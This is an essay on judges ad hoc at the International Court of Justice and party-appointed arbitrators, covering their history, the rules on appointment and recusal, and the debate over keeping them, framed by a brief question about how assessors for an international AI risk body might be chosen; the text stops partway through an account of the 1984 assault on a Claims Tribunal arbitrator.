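# Judges ad hoc, party-appointed arbitrators and recusal: what an AI risk assessment body could borrow

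## How parties come to have a judge of their own choosing

Many of the international courts and arbitral tribunals that settle disputes between states, or between states and foreign companies, let each side choose one of the people who will decide its case. At the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that hears disputes between states, a state can pick a judge ad hoc to sit for one case when no elected judge has its nationality. In arbitration, the parties set up a panel by agreement, usually with three members, and each side can name one member, called a party-appointed arbitrator.

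The practice seems to conflict with one of the oldest rules of procedure, that nobody may be the judge of his own cause. Scott (1920), in *The Project of a Permanent Court of International Justice*, cited Pascal for the rule, which binds even "the most equitable of men". Scott had watched ten jurists draft the statute of the first world court that summer, and their draft contained what looks like an exception to the rule. A judge ad hoc is not the party and makes the same solemn declaration of impartiality as his colleagues, but the party chose him for its own reasons.

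In December 2023 South Africa accused Israel before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) of breaching the Genocide Convention in Gaza. None of the elected judges was South African or Israeli, so each state used its right to choose a judge (ICJ, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, order of 26 January 2024). South Africa chose Dikgang Moseneke, its former deputy chief justice. Israel chose Aharon Barak, a former president of its Supreme Court, whom members of Israel's own government had opposed (Dawn, 2024). With these two additions, seventeen judges instead of fifteen heard South Africa's request for urgent measures.

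Barak resigned that June for family reasons, and Israel replaced him with Ron Shapira. Middle East Eye's *Ron Shapira*, an article critical of the choice, described him as a supporter of the government's judicial reforms. The appointment may last for years, since Israel's final written pleading is not due until 22 May 2029, according to The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines for SA-Israel genocide in Gaza case* (2026).

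### Article 31, step by step

The ICJ has fifteen judges, no two from the same state. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect them in separate votes to nine-year terms. Five seats come up every three years. Most recently, in November 2026, the two bodies chose judges from Britain, France, Jordan, Kenya and Singapore, according to The Times of Israel's *World Court gets 5 new judges; 1 accused Israel of ‘ethnic cleansing’* (2026). Because there are only fifteen seats, most states have no national on the bench at any given time, and a state with one will often face a state without one.

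Under Article 31 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), a national judge, meaning an elected judge who has the nationality of a party to the case, keeps the right to sit. If only one party has a national judge, the other may therefore choose a person to sit as judge. If neither has one, both may choose, as happened in the Gaza case. Parties may waive this right, as Greece and Turkey both once did before the ICJ's predecessor.

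A state need not choose one of its own nationals. Article 31 states only a preference for people whom national groups have already nominated as candidates for the Court. *National Judges and Judges Ad Hoc of the International Court of Justice* (Schwebel, 1999) notes that Albania picked two Czechoslovak lawyers in turn for the Corfu Channel case of the late 1940s. *Separate Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (Shahabuddeen, 1989) mentions a seabed dispute in which Libya chose Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga, a Uruguayan, and Malta chose Jorge Castañeda, a Mexican. A judge ad hoc therefore owes the seat to the party but may not share its nationality, whereas a national judge shares a party's nationality but was elected by the United Nations.

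Several parties "in the same interest" count as one, so a state can lose the right to choose a judge. The Court settles any doubt about whether parties share an interest. In 1931 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, gave an opinion on a planned customs union between Germany and Austria. Austria and Czechoslovakia both asked to appoint judges, and the Court refused both because judges from states with the same interest were already sitting. Five judges dissented from the refusal to Austria. The ICJ applied the same idea in Yugoslavia's cases against NATO members over the 1999 bombing. British, Dutch and French judges were on the bench, so the judges other NATO states had chosen did not sit when the Court heard the preliminary objections.

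When the Court forms a chamber of a few judges for a particular case, the President asks one or two members to give up their places to the parties' judges, so that the chamber does not grow. In 1982, Canada and the United States took their dispute over the maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine to a chamber of five. It already had an American member, and Judge Ruda agreed to stand down for a judge of Canada's choice.

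Judges ad hoc take part "on terms of complete equality with their colleagues", which includes a full vote. They must meet the Statute's general standard of character and legal competence, make the solemn declaration, and follow its rules on earlier involvement in a case and on stepping aside (Articles 17 and 24). Elected judges may not hold any other professional occupation, but Article 31 does not extend that ban to judges ad hoc. The United Nations, not the choosing state, pays judges ad hoc, at a daily rate that the General Assembly sets.

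The Rules of Court, which the judges draw up themselves, also bar a President from presiding over a case if he or she has the nationality of a party. Yuji Iwasawa, the President as of April 2026, is Japanese, so in a case to which Japan was a party he would not preside but would still vote.

In 1989, Shahabuddeen considered whether the state or the Court appoints a judge ad hoc, after one of the two judges ad hoc in a boundary case between El Salvador and Honduras had died and Honduras had named a successor. He admitted that the texts could be read both ways, but concluded on balance that the state makes the appointment by choosing, and that the Court can only check whether there is a ground for keeping the person off the case. Barak's departure fits that reading. An elected judge who resigns writes to the President of the Court, but JURIST's *Israel judge on ICJ genocide panel resigns citing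 personal reasons* (2024) reported that Barak's publicly circulated resignation letter was addressed to Israel's prime minister.

### The choice of 1920

Shahabuddeen called the judge ad hoc "a limited carry-over from arbitral experience", and the practice of parties choosing members of a tribunal is older than any permanent international court. Under the Jay Treaty of 1794, Britain and the United States set up mixed commissions to settle a disputed river boundary and the claims of merchants and creditors. Each government named its own commissioners, who then picked a further member, by lot if they could not agree. The *Alabama* tribunal, which ruled in 1872 on Britain's responsibility for Confederate warships built in its yards, had one member named by each party and three named by Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. Governments used to this practice expected to have their own member on the panel.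 *The Role of the Judge ad hoc in Interstate Litigation* (2021), a study of how judges ad hoc work today, traces the seat to these tribunals and suggests that it may be best understood as a "historical anomaly".

Parties can choose the members of an arbitral panel because it exists only for their dispute, but a permanent court's judges are already in place when a case arrives. The Advisory Committee of Jurists faced this difficulty in 1920, when the League of Nations asked it to draft a statute for the Permanent Court. *Permanent Court of International Justice* (1920), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that five of the Committee's ten members came from the great powers and five from smaller states. Scott, who attended as adviser to the American member, Elihu Root, wrote that the question of national judges threatened more than once to split the Committee.

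When only one party had a national on the bench, the parties could be treated equally either by removing that judge or by giving the other side a judge too. *Judges ad hoc in Advisory Proceedings* (Jiménez de Aréchaga, 1971) calls these methods subtraction and addition. Jiménez de Aréchaga was an elected judge when he wrote it, and Libya chose him as a judge ad hoc a decade later.

The Committee had earlier models for adding judges to a court. The most elaborate was the International Prize Court, which a 1907 conference at The Hague designed to hear cases about ships captured in war. The great powers were always to have judges on it. A smaller state at war could ask for its own appointee to sit, and the court would then remove another judge by lot, but never a great power's. A neutral state could appoint an assessor, an expert with no vote. The Prize Court never opened. Drafts of 1910 and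 1914 for a general court, also never put into effect, would have let a state without a judge on the bench appoint one.

Mineichiro Adatci, the Japanese member, proposed at the Committee's first working session that a state without a judge on the court should appoint a temporary one. Scott thought this was "bound to prevail" unless the large states agreed to withdraw their own judges. They refused, and also rejected a compromise under which their nationals would join the deliberations as non-voting assessors. Scott was not a neutral witness, since he worked for a foundation that had committed itself to getting the court established. But Jiménez de Aréchaga also concluded, half a century later, that the judge ad hoc could not be abolished unless the great powers offered to let their own judges stand aside, which none had done.

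Scott also gave reasons of principle. A judge from the country concerned could explain its law to the others, and states would trust a court on which they had a judge. He thought a larger bench would limit the effect of bias. On a bench of three, two judges from the litigating states would naturally influence the result, but on a bench of eleven, nine "indifferent persons" would decide, with the other two there to inform them. By that reasoning, the Gaza bench, with fifteen elected judges and two chosen by the parties, is safer still, though the argument assumes that the fifteen are impartial.

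The Committee adopted the article without dissent. Sweden objected that a court whose only duty is to administer justice would gain nothing from having national interests represented in its deliberations, and that judges chosen by the parties belonged in arbitration. It did not press the objection, and the League's Assembly approved the scheme unanimously. The ICJ's Statute kept it in 1945 with little change.

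It took longer to settle whether the scheme also covered advisory opinions, in which the court answers a legal question for an international body and binds nobody. In 1925 the Permanent Court advised on the frontier between Turkey and Iraq, then under British control, with a British judge on the bench and no Turkish one. Some of the judges thought this unfair, but a first attempt to change the rules failed. In 1927 a committee of three judges supported the change. It observed that the Statute could have achieved equality by "making allegiance a disqualification" but had instead allowed judges ad hoc. The Court then voted nine to two to allow them whenever an advisory question concerned an existing dispute between states.

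Schwebel, an ICJ judge, quotes another passage of the same report, in which the committee wrote that no influence on men is "more powerful, more pervasive, or more subtle" than the tie of allegiance to their country. The three judges accepted that this influence exists and wanted it on both sides, so they argued for giving more states a judge of their own. The new rule did not create an automatic right. In 1971 the ICJ refused South Africa a judge ad hoc, by ten votes to five, in the advisory proceedings on its presence in Namibia.

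### How an arbitral tribunal is formed

In arbitration the parties have more influence, because there is no standing bench for their choices to join. A common procedure comes from the Arbitration Rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), model rules that parties can adopt in a contract or treaty. For a tribunal of three, each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose the third, who presides. If one side fails to appoint within thirty days, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a third within thirty days, an appointing authority makes the appointment. This is an outside person or institution that also rules on requests to remove arbitrators. If the parties have not agreed on an appointing authority, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague designates one. When there are several claimants or several respondents, each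 group must agree on a single arbitrator, much as states in the same interest count as one party at the ICJ.

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, handles claims by foreign investors against states. Its founding convention lets the parties agree on the size of the tribunal and the method of appointment. If they do not agree, the tribunal has three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and the two sides must agree on the third, who presides. If the tribunal is still incomplete after ninety days, either side can ask the President of the World Bank, who chairs ICSID's Administrative Council, to appoint the remaining arbitrators.

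ICSID also requires a majority of the arbitrators to come from states other than the respondent state and the investor's home state, unless the parties have agreed on every member. In practice, neither side can appoint a compatriot to a three-member tribunal without the other's consent. The ICJ allows a judge who shares a party's nationality to sit, and compensates the other party by letting it choose a judge. ICSID lets both sides choose an arbitrator but largely excludes their nationals. Because each side chooses one of the three members, the presiding arbitrator will often hold the deciding vote. The parties also bear the tribunal's costs, including the arbitrators' fees.

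### Independence and impartiality

Both systems require the chosen member to be independent and impartial. Independence is the absence of ties, such as money, employment or instructions, between a decision-maker and a party. Impartiality is the absence of a leaning towards one side or one result. A person can be independent without being impartial. Barak had opponents inside the government that chose him, so it seems unlikely that he would take its instructions. In *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Barak* (2024), he wrote that surviving the Kaunas ghetto as a child had affected him as a judge, making him deeply aware of the importance of Israel's existence and a strong believer in human dignity. Those two convictions may favour different results in a case about Gaza, and he voted for two of the six measures ordered, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Julia Sebutinde, who supported Israel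 on all counts, new ICJ vice pres*.

Elected judges face the same question. After the November 2026 election, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations complained that one of the winners, Mahmoud Hmoud of Jordan, had accused Israel in the Security Council in October 2023 of war crimes.

Three procedures deal with doubts about the independence or impartiality of a judge or arbitrator. Disclosure is the duty to reveal facts that might raise such doubts. Recusal is a judge's withdrawal from a case, by the judge's own choice or by decision of the court. A challenge is a party's formal request to remove an arbitrator for lack of independence or impartiality.

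Lawyers who have studied party-chosen judges disagree about whether to keep them. Some would keep them because states and companies accept a tribunal more readily when they have helped form it. Others would abolish them and, at the ICJ, also have judges stand aside in cases involving their own country, a change the great powers refused in 1920. A third group would keep them but tighten the rules on who may be chosen, what that person must disclose and when he or she must withdraw. The same disagreement now bears on proposals for an international AI risk assessment body, which would judge how dangerous AI systems are on behalf of states that mostly did not build them. The governments and companies behind those systems know the most about them and have the most to lose from a bad verdict. Should they have any say in who the assessors are, and if so, under which of the rules that courts and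 arbitrators have tried?

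## The case for letting each side choose a member

Lawyers who would keep the chosen member give four main reasons: the practice keeps the parties equal, brings in someone who knows a party's law and circumstances, assures the losing side that the tribunal heard it, and makes the tribunal less likely to agree too quickly. These reasons favor rather different people. Someone who knows a state's law well will usually come from that state, but if the tribunal rules against the state, a foreign member's agreement might carry more weight with everyone else.

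### Equality between the parties

Schwebel's *National Judges and Judges Ad Hoc of the International Court of Justice* defends both kinds of judge. It opens with the 1927 report on the tie of allegiance, in which the three judges also called the representation of the litigants the fundamental problem of international courts. Schwebel's defence does not require judges to be free of national feeling, as long as neither party faces a bench where that feeling favours only its opponent.

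The practice has a similar purpose in arbitration. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, points out that companies go to arbitration largely to avoid the other side's home courts. If each side appoints an arbitrator of its own nationality or legal background, neither legal culture dominates the tribunal. She also sees the two appointees as a check on each other. When the presiding arbitrator agrees with one, the other is meant to test the reasons for that agreement.

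But equality alone is no reason to add a judge rather than remove one, which was the choice the drafters faced in 1920. It also doesn't explain why Article 31 lets each party choose a judge when neither has a national on the bench, since the parties are then already equal. South Africa and Israel were in this position in the Gaza case, so the seats of Moseneke and Barak need some other justification.

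An equal right to choose may also produce an unequal tribunal. Rogers recounts how a tribunal of six heard the dispute over Alaska's boundary with Canada early in the twentieth century. The United States and Britain, which then controlled Canada's foreign affairs, each appointed three members. The Americans were Henry Cabot Lodge, who was notorious for his hostility to Britain; a former senator who had publicly endorsed the American position; and Elihu Root, then Secretary of War, who later sat on the 1920 Committee. President Theodore Roosevelt wrote to them repeatedly about the need to win. Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, later described them as "neither judicial by position nor by character".

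A state that expects its opponent to appoint a partisan has reason to do the same. The arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto, whom Rogers cites, compares the choice of arbitrators to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides could appoint impartial people, but neither wants to risk being the only one to do so.

### Knowledge of a party's law and circumstances

Scott thought in 1920 that a judge from the country concerned could explain its law to the others. Schwebel's example concerns politics more than law. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. One disputed fact was whether Nicaragua was itself arming guerrillas in neighbouring El Salvador. The Democratic majority in Congress opposed the Reagan administration's policy on Nicaragua, but after intelligence briefings it agreed with the administration that Nicaragua was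 supplying the guerrillas.

To someone who follows American politics, this is strong evidence because it came from people with a motive to deny what it showed. Nicaragua itself had introduced the evidence, and its counsel had called one of the congressional reports "authoritative and substantial", but the Court gave the evidence no weight in its 1986 judgment. Schwebel suggests that the Court may have been unable to appreciate what it meant in American politics.

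The example also shows how little a knowledgeable member may achieve. Schwebel sat in that case as the elected American judge, with a full vote. He set out the congressional findings at length in his dissent, but the majority gave them no weight. Perhaps his colleagues disagreed with him about the evidence. They may also have discounted his explanation because he was American, in which case the nationality that gave him the knowledge also made him less persuasive.

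In 1933 the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht saw a "level of unreality" in the claim, repeated "with melancholy frequency", that a bench needs national judges to be properly informed of a party's views. Brower and Lando (2020) quote the passage in *Judges ad hoc of the International Court of Justice*, although they defend the institution. A party can already explain its law and its politics through its written pleadings, counsel and experts, and the other side can answer them. A judge who supplies the same information in the deliberation room is in effect giving evidence that the other party cannot hear or contest, which seems a stronger objection than Lauterpacht's.

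States often seem to choose judges ad hoc for reasons other than local knowledge. When Qatar sued the United Arab Emirates under the convention against racial discrimination, both judges ad hoc who heard the 2018 request for urgent measures, Jean-Pierre Cot and Yves Daudet, were French, as was one of the elected judges, Ronny Abraham. In a dispute between Nicaragua and Colombia over the seabed, the judges ad hoc were an American and a Russian, and the Court already had an elected judge of each nationality. These four states probably did not choose their appointees for expertise in the states' own law.

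### The losing side's confidence that it was heard

A state that goes to a tribunal gives up the power to decide the matter itself, and Rogers accepts that some control over who sits on the tribunal softens that loss. V. V. Veeder, an English arbitrator, made a stronger claim about the *Alabama* case. He thought the most important contribution of the British and American members was simply that their governments had appointed them, because without the right to appoint members there would have been no treaty and no award. In many surveys, users of arbitration also say they prefer to choose a member, but that is weaker evidence than a refusal to arbitrate without that right would be.

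*Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht* (Lauterpacht, 1993) is the best-known account of what the chosen member should do to justify this confidence. Bosnia chose Elihu Lauterpacht, Hersch's son, as judge ad hoc when it sued Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention. He began by rejecting the common assumption that a judge ad hoc represents a state and has committed himself in advance to its position. He had made the same solemn declaration as the elected judges, and his appointment by a party did not weaken it.

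But he also thought that the drafters had created the seat so that a party with no judge of its nationality could join in the Court's work, and that this gave the judge ad hoc a "special obligation". The judge ad hoc must try to ensure, as far as is reasonable, that the judges fully appreciate every relevant argument in favour of the appointing party when they deliberate. The judge ad hoc should also reflect those arguments in any separate or dissenting opinion, but need not accept them.

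This duty covers only relevant arguments and requires an effort rather than a particular result. It applies to the discussion among the judges and to the judge's own written opinion, but not to the vote, so a judge ad hoc could meet it in full and still vote against the state that chose him.

Lauterpacht's own record in the case gives some idea of how this worked. In September 1993 he voted for the operative parts of the Court's order, although he would have liked more detail in places, and his opinion went through Bosnia's ten requests in turn. Lauterpacht (1996), in *Declaration of Judge Lauterpacht*, agreed with most of the judgment upholding the Court's jurisdiction but could not vote for one paragraph, which implied that Yugoslavia's conduct had given the Court no jurisdiction beyond what the Genocide Convention provided. He did not want to seem inconsistent with what he had written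 about this in 1993. Lauterpacht (1997), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht*, began by quoting his formula and said he was writing to carry it out. He evidently saw the duty as a reason to write separately, whether or not he disagreed with his colleagues.

In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000), Egypt's appointee, Don Wallace, wrote a two-sentence statement concurring in the entire award and adding only that he was not persuaded that interest should compound quarterly. Rogers argues that such a statement may do more to convince the losing party than a unanimous award alone. A party that sees only a unanimous award may suspect that its arbitrator gave in, whereas a small objection shows that he was paying attention and still thought the party should lose.

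Brower and Lando extend the argument from the losing party to the Court's general reputation. Critics say that judges ad hoc, who are meant to prevent bias and the appearance of it, lack impartiality. Brower and Lando reply that recent appointments make the Court as a whole look more impartial. States now choose former elected judges more often than before. When elected judges stood aside in three cases involving their own countries, Germany, France and Russia each replaced them with a former member of the Court.

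Judges ad hoc have also gone on to become elected members of the Court. Brower and Lando list ten who won election after their cases had ended, five of them within three years. Four of the elected judges in office when they wrote, including the President, Abdulqawi Yusuf, had earlier been judges ad hoc. They also cite the practice of appointing non-nationals, as in the case between Qatar and the Emirates. A state that chooses a foreigner with a reputation to protect does not appear to be sending a delegate.

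Brower served as a judge ad hoc and Lando as a legal officer at the Court, so neither was a disinterested observer. Their figures show whom states choose, but readers have to infer why. A former elected judge knows his old colleagues and how they deliberate, which would appeal just as much to a state that only wanted to win. The appointment of non-nationals is better evidence of distance from the appointing government, but it weakens the argument that judges ad hoc bring inside knowledge of a country, so it is hard to use both arguments to defend the same seat.

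A more serious difficulty is that the parties' confidence may come partly from an expectation of favour. Martin Hunter, a prominent arbitrator, once wrote that he looked for someone with "the maximum predisposition towards my client but with the minimum appearance of bias", though he reportedly tried to retract the remark. If that is what parties want, a rule that made their appointees truly impartial would remove some of their confidence. Yuval Shany, another scholar whom Rogers cites, openly accepts a trade-off in which more party control brings less independence but more confidence. Rogers objects that this counts only the parties' confidence. People who had no part in choosing a member also have to be able to trust an international tribunal.

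### Protection against groupthink

Rogers finds the usual defences unattractive because they avoid the critics' main charge, that party appointment introduces bias into a tribunal that should be impartial. She instead accepts that chosen members have leanings, although she disputes several studies that claim to measure them. She argues that everyone who decides cases has biases, and that abolishing party appointment would not remove them. She cites a line of research which found that people facing a complex decision unconsciously simplify it until one option looks compelling and the other weak. She concludes that a tribunal needs members who will test each other's assumptions.

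For the group side of the problem, she relies on Irving Janis, the Yale psychologist who developed the theory of groupthink in the 1970s. Janis asked why President Kennedy's able advisers had gone along with the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and why naval officers in Hawaii had ignored the possibility of an attack on Pearl Harbor despite intercepted Japanese messages. He concluded that members of a close-knit group may want unanimity so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, later explained that the circumstances of the discussion had stopped him from raising his doubts about the invasion.

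Janis's remedy was to have a different member act as devil's advocate at each meeting, arguing against the majority's position in a low-key way and with the skill of a good lawyer.

Rogers thinks arbitral tribunals are especially prone to groupthink. Arbitrators come from a small pool that insiders call a club or a mafia, and they depend on one another for recommendations and future appointments. Their fees may also discourage argument, because under some rules the fee depends on the amount in dispute. She estimates that an arbitrator in a $200 million case at the International Chamber of Commerce would receive about $400,000 on average, whether he gave way early or held out for a better decision. Most awards are confidential, and no higher court reviews their substance.

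Rogers argues that party-appointed arbitrators already do the work of a devil's advocate, and do it better. Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, who reassessed Janis's work in their book *Wiser* (2015), did not strongly endorse his remedy of appointing a devil's advocate. Experiments with it had given mixed results, which they attributed to the role's artificiality. Everyone knows the objections are part of the role, so colleagues may discount them, and the person who plays it loses nothing if they do. Genuine dissenters had done better in some experiments. On Rogers's account, a party-appointed arbitrator is likely to be a genuine dissenter, because the party chose someone whose education, experience and legal culture inclined that person towards its case. Critics complain of this leaning, but it also gives the arbitrator a motive to challenge colleagues.

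The argument is ingenious, but the research behind it is weaker than its fame suggests. A 2005 review concluded that some thirty years of work had largely failed to support Janis's more ambitious predictions, and Sunstein and Hastie compared the details of his theory to a work of literature. Rogers reports both judgments and relies on a more modest claim that has held up better, that cohesive groups tend to suppress dissent.

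A bigger difficulty for Rogers is that the tribunals she describes already have party-appointed arbitrators. In the studies of investment arbitration she discusses, between 78 and 84 per cent of awards were unanimous, which she treats as a sign that tribunals discourage dissent. If so, party appointment did not prevent the problem it is supposed to solve. Rogers could answer that the useful challenge comes before the award and doesn't result in a written dissent, and she does mention anecdotes in which a threatened dissent made a tribunal deal with the issues more thoroughly. Testing this would require comparing these tribunals with similar ones whose members were appointed by an institution.

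The chosen member also has a narrower interest than Janis's devil's advocate. He has reason to object when the majority leans against his party. But if both parties share a mistaken assumption, or an error would hurt only people outside the case, neither side's member has a particular reason to object.

### A vote or only a voice

Lauterpacht's formula requires a judge ad hoc to speak in deliberations and to write, and someone without a vote could do both. A non-voting member could also explain a country's law or politics, as the assessors proposed in 1907 and 1920 would have done. The two sides would still be equal if neither side's member had a vote.

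It is harder to judge whether an appointee without a vote would give each side confidence in the body. In the *Alabama* case the two parties' appointees were a minority on a tribunal of five, so neither government needed control of the result to take part. But both appointees could vote, and a government might reasonably doubt that the other members would listen to someone whose agreement they never needed.

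Rogers's argument is the best reason for keeping the vote. If colleagues discount a devil's advocate because the role is artificial, they may also discount a member who can only talk. A vote gives them some reason to answer that member, but it does not guarantee influence. Jan Paulsson, an arbitrator and leading critic of party appointment, has observed that when a party appoints a partisan, the other two members may deliberate in a "zone of shared confidence" that the partisan cannot enter. The partisan then has a vote but little effect on the discussion. The right to publish a separate opinion may do more, because the majority knows that readers will see any argument it failed to answer. A tribunal could give that right to a non-voting member.

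Instead of letting each side choose a member, a court could ask one of its own judges to look after each side's arguments. This would remove the worry about partiality, but that judge would be acting under an assignment, like Janis's devil's advocate, and might be no more persuasive than one. Lauterpacht expects a judge chosen by one side to press its arguments out of duty, whatever he thinks of them, while Rogers expects a chosen arbitrator to press them well because he is inclined to believe them.

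The size of the bench also affects whether members chosen by the parties need a vote. If the ICJ took the vote away from judges ad hoc, it would still have up to fifteen elected judges to decide the case. In a three-member arbitration, the same change would leave only the presiding arbitrator with a vote and make the other two advisers. To keep a collective decision, the parties would have to pay for more neutral arbitrators.

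One advantage of a chosen member does depend on the vote. Robert Smit, a lawyer whom Rogers cites, asks whether an arbitrator serves the appointing party better by dissenting or by negotiating a less adverse unanimous award. An arbitrator willing to join the others on liability may get them to reduce damages, interest or costs in return. A losing party would value such a bargain highly, but it has little to do with being heard and is hard to reconcile with the impartiality Lauterpacht insisted on.

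## The case for excluding nationals and party appointees

Abolitionists would remove the party-appointed arbitrator and the judge ad hoc, and several would also take elected ICJ judges off any case involving their own country. They think a party chooses someone in the hope of a favourable vote, that the person knows this, and that an oath of impartiality does not change it. They therefore expect an appointee to favour that party, for example by bargaining down the damages it must pay.

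### Why a chosen member might lean

Hersch Lauterpacht made much of this argument in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933). He thought the most important question about the impartiality of international judges was how they behave as nationals of a state (quoted in Kirchmair 2022, *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism*). He saw no reason to be more lenient about a breach of impartiality in an international court than in a domestic one. But he placed much of his hope in the will of the judges themselves, who had to see the international community as just as real as any state, "with an equal claim to allegiance".

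Later critics have paid more attention to the pressures on judges themselves. An ICJ judge who wants a second nine-year term generally needs the support of his or her government. Thomas Buergenthal, an American who sat on the Court from 2000 to 2010, wrote in 2006 that judges hoping for renomination would probably feel this pressure when their own state was a party. Kirchmair also repeats the story of an international judge who refused to comply when the office of a large country's president called with instructions on how to rule and a threat that the judge described as blackmail.

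A judge ad hoc has no term to renew, but owes the seat directly to a party. In 1993 Elihu Lauterpacht rejected the idea that such a judge is committed in advance, but he sounded less sure in a discussion published in 1997. He described an unspoken premise that a judge ad hoc or a national judge will inevitably favour the country concerned, or feel strong emotional pressure to do so, and he feared the premise was correct. Kirchmair thinks the voting record supports it, citing a study in which judges sided with their home state about nine times in ten.

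Jan Paulsson applied the argument to arbitration in a lecture in Miami in April 2010. He called the problem moral hazard, an insurance term for the temptation to behave worse when someone else bears the loss. According to Mourre's *Are unilateral appointments defensible?* (2010), Paulsson denied that parties have any right to appoint an arbitrator on their own. He thought the practice incompatible with impartial dispute resolution, because nobody can expect a party to accept an award from its opponent's arbitrator. His lecture challenged the claim that party appointment builds confidence, since an appointment that may reassure one side gives the other a reason for suspicion.

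Paulsson wanted a neutral body to select any arbitrators the parties could not choose jointly. As a compromise, he was willing to consider letting each side pick from a judiciously compiled list of qualified people.

In *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy?*, Paulsson (2017) described his idea as a modest proposal for a default rule under which both sides would agree on all three arbitrators or an institution would appoint them. The parties could still agree to name one each, but only after a dispute had arisen, when the claimant could judge whether the other side was likely to behave decently.

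His evidence included an investment case against Costa Rica in which one of the party-appointed arbitrators was an experienced Miami lawyer sitting in his first ICSID case. The tribunal decided several issues by two votes to one, with the presiding arbitrator always in the majority and each of the other two sometimes dissenting. In his dissenting opinion, the lawyer wrote that party appointment had created "an uncomfortable aura of conflict". He said he had worked hard to neutralise it and was sure his fellow appointee had too, but he thought only the presiding arbitrator was free of an inherent conflict. He recommended that ICSID consider prohibiting party appointment.

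This is one newcomer's impression, but it carries some weight because he was describing his own role. Other arbitrators share the unease to some degree. *Screening Arbitrator Appointments* (2017), an article by the law firm Aceris Law, cites survey results in which 83 per cent of practitioners favoured unilateral appointment, compared with 66 per cent of arbitrators, which is still a clear majority. Critics also cite Albert Jan van den Berg's finding that nearly all the dissents he counted in investment cases came from the arbitrator appointed by the losing side.

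### Why a second partisan does not cure the first

Albert de Lapradelle, the French member of the 1920 Committee, doubted that a judge ad hoc could balance the other party's national judge. He said it might produce "theoretical equality" but would not put the parties in exactly the same situation. An elected judge has worked with the other judges for several years, while a judge ad hoc joins them for one case. The Court's later practice supports him, because its members rarely, if ever, elect a judge ad hoc to the committee that drafts a judgment.

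De Lapradelle wanted the national judge to withdraw and an assessor to take the vacant place. Bernard Loder, the Dutch member and later the first president of the Permanent Court, wanted to delete the whole article. He thought it brought "the idea of arbitration instead of justice" into a court, and the most he would accept was assessors. Root replied that an assessor's lower rank would satisfy neither the great powers nor the small ones.

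Kirchmair suggests that when a judge ad hoc appears to sit for one party, the other party's national judge may even feel more inclined to favour their own state. He does not test this, and a test would be hard to design.

The clearest failures of balance come from cases with more than two states. In Yugoslavia's cases against ten NATO members, five of the ten already had judges on the bench, and others could choose a judge ad hoc. Yugoslavia had only one judge ad hoc, Milenko Kreća, who wrote in a dissent that it should have had five if the aim was to equalise the parties. Libya had a similar difficulty in its cases against the United States and Britain over the Lockerbie bombing. The Court decided that the two respondents did not share an interest, so the American judge sat in the case against Britain, and Britain could also choose a judge.

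Even a bench perfectly balanced between the parties would protect only them. An ICJ judgment binds only the parties, but other states and later courts rely on its interpretation of the law. Kirchmair argues that the Court now serves a wider community, and that a bench arranged to suit two litigants belongs to a time when international law mostly concerned relations between pairs of states. Rogers makes much the same criticism of arbitration, but would keep party appointment.

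### Stepping aside under Article 24

States would find it very hard to agree to amend the ICJ's Statute, so Kirchmair proposes a change that the judges could make themselves. Article 24 lets a judge withdraw from a case for "some special reason", a phrase the drafters chose to cover more than the Statute's specific grounds of incompatibility. Under his proposal, a judge whose country was a party would treat nationality as a special reason and withdraw.

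Kirchmair argues that if one party's national judge were excluded, the other party would have no national judge to match and would lose its right under Article 31 to choose a judge, leaving neither side with a judge of its own.

Two provisions might let a state name a replacement when a judge of its nationality withdraws for that reason. Article 31 lets both parties choose a judge ad hoc when neither has a national on the bench, but Kirchmair reads this as covering only cases in which neither had a national on the Court to begin with. The Rules of Court let a party choose a judge ad hoc if the elected judge of its nationality "is or becomes unable to sit", but he argues that a judge who withdraws because of nationality is not "unable" in this sense. Tom Dannenbaum, another critic of the nationality rules, disagrees and thinks a state whose judge properly withdraws may name a replacement.

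Practice so far is closer to Dannenbaum's reading, since Germany, France and Russia each named a replacement when their elected judges stood aside. These cases do not settle the matter, because Kirchmair assumes that no judge has ever withdrawn solely because of nationality. But if Dannenbaum is right, the proposal could backfire. A state would replace a judge elected by the United Nations with one it had picked for the case, and its opponent would also have a judge of its own choosing.

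Even on Kirchmair's reading, the proposal would leave many judges ad hoc in place. In the Gaza case there was no national judge to step aside, so both states would still have had the right to choose a judge ad hoc. The case would have gone without them only if both states had agreed. Under the Rules, a party can offer not to choose a judge if the other party does the same. Belgium and the Netherlands went without judges ad hoc in a frontier dispute in the 1950s, as did Cambodia and Thailand in their dispute over the temple of Preah Vihear.

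The plan is attractive because a single judge could begin it without the consent of the great powers. If other judges did not follow, the states facing them would keep the right to a judge ad hoc and would be no worse off than they are now. But a judge who wanted another term would be giving up a seat that the home government values, perhaps shortly before asking for its support. Buergenthal also favoured replacing the present system with one in which national judges do not take part.

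Dannenbaum would instead drop the rule that no two judges may share a nationality and have the Court stop treating nationality as relevant to a judge's role. He thinks judges might then no longer see themselves as national judges. Kirchmair is unsure whether this is a workable plan or mere speculation.

### The assault on Judge Mangård

In September 1984, two arbitrators appointed by Iran to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague assaulted a Swedish colleague, Nils Mangård. The January 1981 agreements that freed 52 American hostages in Tehran had created the tribunal to decide claims arising from the break between the two countries. Most of these claims were by American companies and individuals against Iran.

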